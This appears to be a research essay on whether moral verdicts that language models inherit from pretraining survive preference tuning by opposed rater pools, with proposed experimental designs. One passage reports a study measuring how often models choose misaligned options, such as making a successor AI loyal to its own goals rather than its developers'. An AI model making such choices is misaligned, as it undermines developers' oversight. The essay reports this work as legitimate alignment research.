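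The researchers also found a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its values as well. The result is more a warning about training methods than evidence that 630,000 pairs are too few.

Each point in these comparisons is a single trained model, so the comparisons don't show how much the gaps depend on the random seed. The runs also used small models. The difference between Llama and Gemma appears in ready-made reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, but a larger base model could need more or less preference data to overcome it.

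### How many ratings a pool supplies

Studies of rater pools usually have much less data than this. The table compares the 100,000 figure with the sizes of the datasets discussed in earlier sections.

| Preference data | Size |
|---|---|
| Community Alignment, all five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
| Needed to mitigate the Llama–Gemma gap, by Christian and colleagues' estimate | about 100,000 pairs |
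| PRISM, everyone, as Sana and colleagues used it | 57,750 pairs |
| PRISM's US subset | 9,541 pairs |
| Sana and colleagues' lottery panel | 5,737 pairs |
| Liberal or conservative pool in Ali and colleagues' study | at most 1,040 ratings per quality |
| One country in the student project | about 600 pairs |

Only Community Alignment exceeds 100,000 comparisons. If its five countries contributed equally, each would have about 47,000, and dividing a country's raters by politics would leave fewer in each group. Other public collections that record disagreement between raters are no larger. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four of them, with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each before any division into pools.

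The smallest controlled run used 13,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the lottery panel supplied. So a reward model trained on a typical pool's ratings will probably keep most of its base model's leanings about words like these. If two opposed pools' reward models are built on the same base, they will then share those leanings.

Changing a value can take only a few thousand ratings, rather than 100,000, when every pair bears on that value. Christian and colleagues used general preference data, in which few pairs would have set freedom against love. Agiza and colleagues shifted models' political answers with under 3,000 pairs, and *Value Drifts* reversed some stances with 9,453. Both studies used DPO, but the difference in values between paired responses should matter to a reward model too.

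Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on PRISM in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They represented each answer by the internal activations of an off-the-shelf Llama-based reward model, then fitted a score with one part shared by all users and one specific to each user. When they altered the data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, the scores' accuracy on held-out choices rose from 54% to 83%, with no more ratings per person. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a strong disagreement of this kind.

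With the real ratings, the individual parts did not reliably help. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Scarce data can't fully explain this, since restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. The raters may have agreed about most of the answers they saw. Or the Llama-based representation may leave out whatever distinguishes them, in which case a shared base would be hiding the disagreement. Eldagla and colleagues looked for differences between individuals, so pooling many people's ratings could still reveal differences between groups.

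None of these experiments measured how reward models score verdicts on cases. A reward model may score "freedom" above "love" as the greatest thing ever, but that doesn't show how it would score a condemnation of the doctor. The two could plausibly be connected, because people who defend the doctor often appeal to the patient's freedom to choose. A Llama-based reward model might score such answers slightly higher even when its raters rejected their conclusion. But people who condemn him can also appeal to freedom, by arguing that a dying patient is under pressure.

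### Honesty and kindness under two kinds of feedback

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that differences between base models persist after preference training. The study gave tuned models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks a speaker for an opinion. The model is told that the speaker would give the cake one star out of five, and it chooses the speaker's reply from eight phrases such as "not good" and "not amazing". A formula developed for human speakers uses many such choices to estimate how much weight goes to being informative, how much to being kind, and what balance between the two the speaker wants to project.

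The researchers trained eight models, one for each combination of two instruction-tuned bases (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF), and two methods (DPO and PPO). UltraFeedback rewards qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF puts more emphasis on avoiding harm. All eight models first went through SFT on the preferred answers.

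The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback made both bases more informative than HH-RLHF did, so the feedback had an effect. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under either dataset and either method, and training did not close the gap. This matches Christian and colleagues' reward models, where the gap narrowed early but persisted. Murthy and colleagues say only that the base "may have an outsized impact", which is appropriately cautious because they compared two bases. Being tactful about a bad cake is also different from making a moral judgment, and the two datasets did not represent opposed rater pools.

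With DPO, Qwen's balance was almost purely informative, near 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama's stayed closer to the middle. With PPO, all four combinations of base and dataset ended near 0.7. Every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which has a Llama 3 base. Sharing a reward model could explain this convergence, though the models did not converge on the other measures. ArmoRM was also trained on parts of both feedback datasets, so the convergence may have come from that data rather than from Llama's pretraining.

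### Testing a reward model before using it

Researchers can check for inherited values before they tune anything, since scoring prepared answers is quick. For each test act, they could compare two matched answers, one condemning the act and one permitting it, and record which one each pool's reward model scores higher. Asking both "Was this wrong?" and "Was this acceptable?" guards against a reward model that simply gives high scores to "yes".

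A high score for the condemnation of the doctor could come from the base model or from the ratings. To separate the two, the researchers can train a second reward model on the same pairs with every label reversed. Suppose the condemnation scores 1.4 points above the defence with the real labels and 0.6 points above it with the reversed ones. The average, 1.0, is roughly the gap the reward model would show regardless of the ratings. Half the difference, 0.4, is roughly what the ratings contributed. The split is approximate because training doesn't simply add the two influences together, but if the condemnation still scores higher with the labels reversed, that ranking doesn't depend on the pool.

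The researchers should also build each pool's reward model on at least two bases. Different reward models score on different scales, so it is safer to compare which answer each model ranks first. If the liberal and conservative reward models built on Llama disagree on 6 of 60 acts, while the liberal models built on Llama and Gemma disagree on 20, the choice of base matters more than the choice of raters. Retraining the reward models with different random seeds would show how many of those disagreements are due to chance.

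The answers for this test should come from people or from unrelated models. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that they ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. If a Llama model wrote the condemnation and a Gemma model wrote the defence, a Llama-based reward model might favour the condemnation for its style.

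Using a reward model built on a second base can make the tuning less effective. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to tune one language model separately with each of 17 reward models. The tuned model did much worse on standard tests when the reward model had a different starting point from the language model's, even though all 17 shared its tokenizer. A copy tuned with a mismatched reward model might therefore keep its verdict because the tuning worked badly, so each reward model needs its own positive control.

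Best-of-N sampling avoids part of this difficulty. The language model writes several answers to a question, 16 in that study, and the researcher keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing any parameters. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87, but poorly predicted the results of PPO. A researcher can thus compare what each pool's reward model would select without tuning a copy of the language model for each. However, the method can only select a verdict that the language model already gives in at least one of its 16 answers.

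The remaining check is whether a reward model predicts its own raters' choices. Reward models can resemble one another more than they resemble people. Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper compared ten reward models' rankings of 7,530 things and ideas, such as gravity and sliced bread, with rankings that visitors to a website had produced by choosing between pairs. On average, the models ordered two items the same way as the visitors about 65% of the time and the same way as one another about 78% of the time. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not. Even so, the models shared something that these people lacked, which might come from overlapping preference data or from pretraining.

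To run the check on a rater pool, researchers hold back some of its ratings and count how often the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. The ready-made reward model in Eldagla and colleagues' study was right on 59% of held-out choices in PRISM and 64% in Community Alignment. After they refitted its scores to each dataset, the shared part alone reached 63% and 71%. These figures are better than they look because raters disagree with one another. If a pool splits eight to two on every pair, no single score can be right more than 80% of the time.

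Testing each reward model on both pools is a better way to tell whether the pools taught different things. If the liberal reward model predicts 66% of the liberals' held-out choices and the conservative one predicts 65% of the same choices, the two have learned nearly the same thing, and copies tuned with them will agree for that reason. The researchers should repeat the test on just the pairs whose answers give opposite verdicts, because a reward model can do well overall by learning that people like clear and complete answers, and still follow its base model on whether the doctor acted wrongly.

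The held-out ratings must also come from prompts outside the reward model's training data, since otherwise it could have memorized which answer won. Unusually high accuracy may also reflect an error in how the data were formatted. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model had learned to identify rejected answers by their brackets. When both had the same format, its accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to about 59%.

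## Whether different base models are independent

Building the language model and the reward model on a second base makes the new copies independent of the first ones only if the two bases were trained on different text. Suppose copies of models from two developers all produce answers condemning a doctor who helps a terminally ill patient die, whichever pool rated them. If both developers trained on the same web pages about assisted dying, the second base's agreement should count for less, as a witness's would if both witnesses had read the same newspaper report.

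### Shared web pages and model-written text

Overlap is easiest to document for open models, whose developers publish their training text. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced phrases in moral answers from OLMo-2-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, back to its training data. For English answers, more than 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. A separate group pretrained the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* on 500 billion tokens of DCLM. A researcher who compared copies of OLMo-2 with copies of those models would change the developer, the size and the training recipe, but much less of the training text.

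Meta and Alibaba don't release the pretraining text of Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can't measure how much the two base models share. Where both collections are public, researchers could look for documents that appear in each. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, searched for duplicates within a collection of old Polish text by breaking every document into overlapping five-word sequences. Two documents counted as duplicates if at least 80% of their combined set of sequences appeared in both. The same search across two collections would give a minimum for their overlap. It misses a second edition of a book with different spelling, as Kocur notes, and it also misses translations and paraphrases. Paraphrase probably matters most for moral verdicts, because thousands of people can make the same argument against assisted dying in their own words.

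Newer base models can also share pretraining text that other models wrote. *Alignment Pretraining* used six models to write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems, about 11 billion tokens, for use in pretraining. They included GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two successors of OLMo-2. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model to write short moral comments on 51 million pretraining documents.

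Both groups added this synthetic text on purpose and described it in full, but commercial developers make far more of it. Minder and colleagues say that laboratories already generate synthetic data at the scale of pretraining, and that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining roughly quadruples. Base models from two rival companies could therefore give the same verdict on the doctor because a third company's model wrote part of the training text for both. A base model pretrained on text from before language models were widely used avoids this problem, but it will usually be weaker.

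### Moral categories before any post-training

Bases from different developers share some moral structure before post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined seven purely pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with their instruction-tuned versions. It used the five categories of moral foundations theory, from psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, the researchers gave a model about 200 short scenarios, averaged its internal activations, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. This gave a direction in the model's activations that represents the category. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by category, and measured how far each post lay along the direction.

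In all 35 combinations of model and category, the labelled posts lay further along on average than the comparison texts. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two sets of texts overlapped a great deal. The researchers also took each figure from the layer where separation was greatest, which somewhat overstates the separation.

Instruction tuning changed these separations differently in each family. It strengthened the separation for care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and for sanctity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five categories in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A crossed study that starts from instruction-tuned bases may therefore mistake an effect of a developer's post-training for an effect of pretraining. Starting from the purely pretrained versions avoids this problem.

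Models can share categories without reaching the same verdicts, because a model that can tell that a story is about care may still excuse the person in it. The directions do affect what models answer, since pushing activations along them shifted answers to a moral questionnaire steadily and predictably in 68 of 70 cases. But the common structure could come from overlapping web pages, or it could appear in any large body of human writing, and we can't tell which from seven models pretrained on modern text.

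### One model in six languages

Farid and colleagues tried to separate moral reasoning from particular training text by changing the language of the question. They asked 13 open models (2 to 70 billion parameters) whether actions were permissible, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas included answers from people in each language. On a scale where 1 means always matching the majority of those people, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi.

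The explanations varied less than the verdicts. In five of the six languages, the most common kind of reasoning was utilitarian, which judges acts by their consequences. In Hindi, it was reasoning about duties. But the training text that matched OLMo-2's answers differed by language. DCLM supplied about half of the matches for Chinese and 18% for Russian, and most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer. Farid and colleagues conclude that shared moral reasoning does not require shared training evidence.

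Only about 3% of the words in OLMo-2's English answers matched training text exactly, which weakens the version of the common-corpus explanation in which models reason alike because they repeat the same passages. It barely affects the broader version, in which a model learns a way of reasoning from its whole body of text. A search for identical phrases will match a Russian answer to Russian documents even if the model learned the reasoning behind it from text in another language, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not establish a cause. OLMo-2 learned mainly from English and uses the same parameters for all its languages, so it may apply in Russian what it learned in English.

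The evidence also comes from two different models. Farid and colleagues used a Llama model to classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, but they traced the training text of OLMo-2. They have not shown that the same model reasoned in similar ways while drawing on different training text.

A study of rater pools therefore can't use a second language in place of a second base model. A second language is still an easy way to test whether a copy's verdicts track the correct answer. If a copy condemns the doctor in English and defends him in Hindi, and the translation is sound, at least one verdict is wrong. The low scores in Hindi are a reason to check first that the model understands the question.

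### Changing the pretraining text on purpose

Researchers learn more by changing the pretraining text than by tracing it. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models pretrained on ordinary web text, on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and on web text with about 1% added documents in which AI systems behave either badly or well. The test questions offered an AI system a choice, for example between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it loyal to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

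| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A small amount of text changed the model's answers a lot, even on questions the documents did not cover. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the favourable documents still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI, which had started out worse than the ordinary one, now did better. Post-training had reversed their order, so researchers can't assume that tuned copies differ in the same direction as their bases. Each condition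 was a single training run, and the questions were about how an AI system should use its own power, which is quite different from the doctor example.

Minder and colleagues tested something closer to moral verdicts. They added first-person comments that followed a written constitution to the pretraining data, and tested the models on dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models trained without the comments ranked learning and creativity highest. The models trained on the comments also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often.

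In models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth of the text, that difference was only about 2 points, and the order of values did not change. Model size and the amount of text varied together, so either may explain why the effect appeared only in the larger models.

Minder and colleagues also found that the value rankings of the larger models correlated strongly with those of leading commercial models. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text, so even a very small share of model-written text can make a base model resemble models from other developers. In this case, however, the resemblance may come from the constitution rather than from the Qwen model that wrote the comments.

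The two experiments gave different results on timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding a tenth as much text in a short stage at the end worked almost as well as adding it throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with late insertion and 13.2% with insertion throughout. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, adding comments only at the end did not change the value ranking. The texts and tests differ too much to settle the question. A researcher who wants two bases with different moral views could try late insertion first because it needs less text, but if the bases' views still match, the text may have come too late to affect them.

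### When post-training removes the difference

Post-training can hide or erase what a base model learned. The models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* made safer choices in dilemmas only when their SFT answers had the same style and values as the comments. With ordinary SFT answers to the same prompts, the advantage largely disappeared. The models had arguably still learned the values, since changing the SFT data was enough to bring them out.

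Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied a deliberately instilled value. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. Mid-training is an extra round of next-token prediction between pretraining and post-training. They then trained copies of the model on either general assistance or programming, and tested how well the copies' answers took animals into account.

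| Training after mid-training | Score on 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on programming | 65.2% |
| SFT on general assistance | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general assistance | 15.4% |

The compassion survived SFT on programming but eroded under SFT on general assistance. Under reinforcement learning, the programming copy kept more of it than the general-assistance copy, but both ended far below their starting point after only 1,500 training prompts. Some of the loss may be general damage to the model, since the copy tuned on general assistance by SFT also dropped from 56% to 22% on the test's control questions. None of the five conditions tested the Llama model without the animal texts, so we can't tell from the 60.2% how much compassion the mid-training had added.

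Seawell and colleagues' result suggests a way that a crossed study can mislead. Liberal and conservative raters both reward helpful answers. If that feedback gradually removes a verdict that only one base gave, copies from both bases will end up agreeing, and neither the base nor the pool will seem to matter. To detect this, a researcher needs the verdicts of the untuned bases and of copies tuned on feedback unrelated to morality. It is unknown whether a verdict learned from millions of documents would be removed as easily as one learned from 3,000.

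### Small models trained from scratch on different text

In the stronger test, a researcher would pretrain small base models from scratch with the same architecture and recipe but on deliberately different text, which could vary by period, language or moral tradition. The researcher would record each base model's verdicts, tune every model on the same opposed rater pools in the crossed design, and see which verdicts stay the same when both the pretraining text and the rater pool change.

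Several groups have already trained models on text from before a fixed date, mostly to study history or forecasting. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one, TypewriterLM, and reviewed others in *A Language Model from 1913*. Kocur trained three on Polish text.

| Model | Text | Parameters | Size of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | English, before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
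| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, read 2.6 times |
| Ranke-4B | Several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |

These models differ by period and language. Models divided by moral tradition would be harder to make, because a tradition may not have enough text. A common rule, which Kocur uses, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The Polish collection has about 2.2 tokens to a word, so at that rate a tradition with 100 million words of writing would be enough to train a model with only 11 million parameters. Even the largest Polish model is about a ninth of the size at which Minder and colleagues saw value rankings change. A very small model may give no stable verdict on the doctor, leaving raters no verdict to overturn.

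Keeping later text out is also difficult. Some library catalogues date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from after 1913 ended up in TypewriterLM's training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of its answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Talkie-1930 could name the president of the United States in 1936. Kocur searched the Polish collection for words such as "gestapo" and for phrases containing later dates, then estimated that later text among the transcribed literary works still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole.

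Tests suggest that the separation works fairly well for words and events. The largest Polish model was much worse at predicting vocabulary from after 1918 than older vocabulary, while two modern Polish models were not. The version of TypewriterLM that recalled the most gave correct dates and details for only 0.1% of the events tested from after its cutoff, but it did so for only 6.2% of earlier events, which its training text should have covered. With recall this low, the model could have been trained on plenty of later text without the test detecting it.

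Luo and colleagues add that their tests may miss leaked social values, which are what matter for moral verdicts. A researcher could test for this leakage by having the model judge acts on which opinion has changed since the cutoff. If a base model whose training text supposedly ends in 1913 rates corporal punishment in schools as harshly as a modern base model does, its training data probably includes later text.

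If a modern model writes the example answers for SFT, tuning can also introduce its present-day judgments into every base trained on them. Luo and colleagues reduced this influence by restricting answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Preference pairs raise the same problem, since living liberals and conservatives would be rating answers that a modern model wrote. Researchers could instead build each pair from old texts, with one passage that condemns an act and one that excuses it. Before any tuning, they can measure the base margin by comparing the probabilities that each base gives to "wrong" and "permissible" as the next word of a sentence, which works even for a model that can only continue text.

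Kocur trained the three Polish models for about $104 in total, while each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, or $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. For about $100,000, a researcher could use two such runs to pretrain two bases on ordinary web text with its discussions of assisted dying removed. One base's text would also include documents that condemn assisted dying, and the other's would include documents that defend it. The bases would still share nearly all their text, but they would differ on the point that the raters are trying to change. If each copy then kept its own base's verdict regardless of which pool rated it, that would show that the verdict was inherited. If copies of both bases came to condemn the doctor under both pools, neither inheritance from the added documents nor mirroring could explain it, though something in the shared text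 still might.

### Degrees of independence

Base models trained on separate human writing still have much in common. English and Polish authors before the First World War read many of the same books, and the Polish collection contains 696 translations. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. English writing of those years also contains antisemitism. Copies of a Polish and an English base might therefore produce the same antisemitic judgment, and still produce it after tuning, whichever pool rated them.

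It is more useful to ask which explanations a given separation rules out than to ask whether two bases are independent.

| How the base models differ | Explanation of agreement that this rules out | Shared influences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | An accident of one training run | The text and the training recipe |
| Developer, with overlapping web text | One developer's choices | Web pages and model-written text |
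| No common documents and no model-written text | Repetition of the same documents or of another model's verdict | Opinions and arguments widespread today |
| Period | Opinions that only one period held | Older religious, legal and literary works |
| Language, with translations removed | Opinions confined to one language community | Ideas that crossed between languages |
| Traditions with little historical contact | Doctrines that one borrowed from the other | Human psychology and problems that every society faces |

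Each separation also makes agreement less likely under inheritance, so agreement becomes stronger evidence of tracking. In the earlier example, two bases had a 70% chance of inheriting the same verdict, and agreement multiplied the odds of tracking over inheritance by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If that chance is only 40% for bases from distant traditions, the factor rises to 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The chance can be estimated from how often the untuned bases agree on comparable acts.

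Base models trained on different human texts would still share the influence of human psychology. People everywhere depend on their families, resent cheats and fear violence, and they will condemn some acts in writing for those reasons, whether or not the acts are wrong. The models' agreement would look the same whether these reactions help people notice that an act is wrong, as a defender of tracking could argue, or are a bias common to the species.

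Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing acts that most writers have had some motive to excuse, such as harming outsiders to benefit their own group. If base models trained on texts from distant traditions condemned such harm, and still did so after tuning with raters who defended it, shared self-interest would be a poor explanation for the agreement. A common capacity for sympathy could still explain it.

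Agreement among such base models can hardly be stronger evidence than agreement among the traditions that wrote their training text, and scholars can study those traditions without training any models. But with models, a researcher can also give each one the same new case and measure how much opposing feedback it takes to change its answer.
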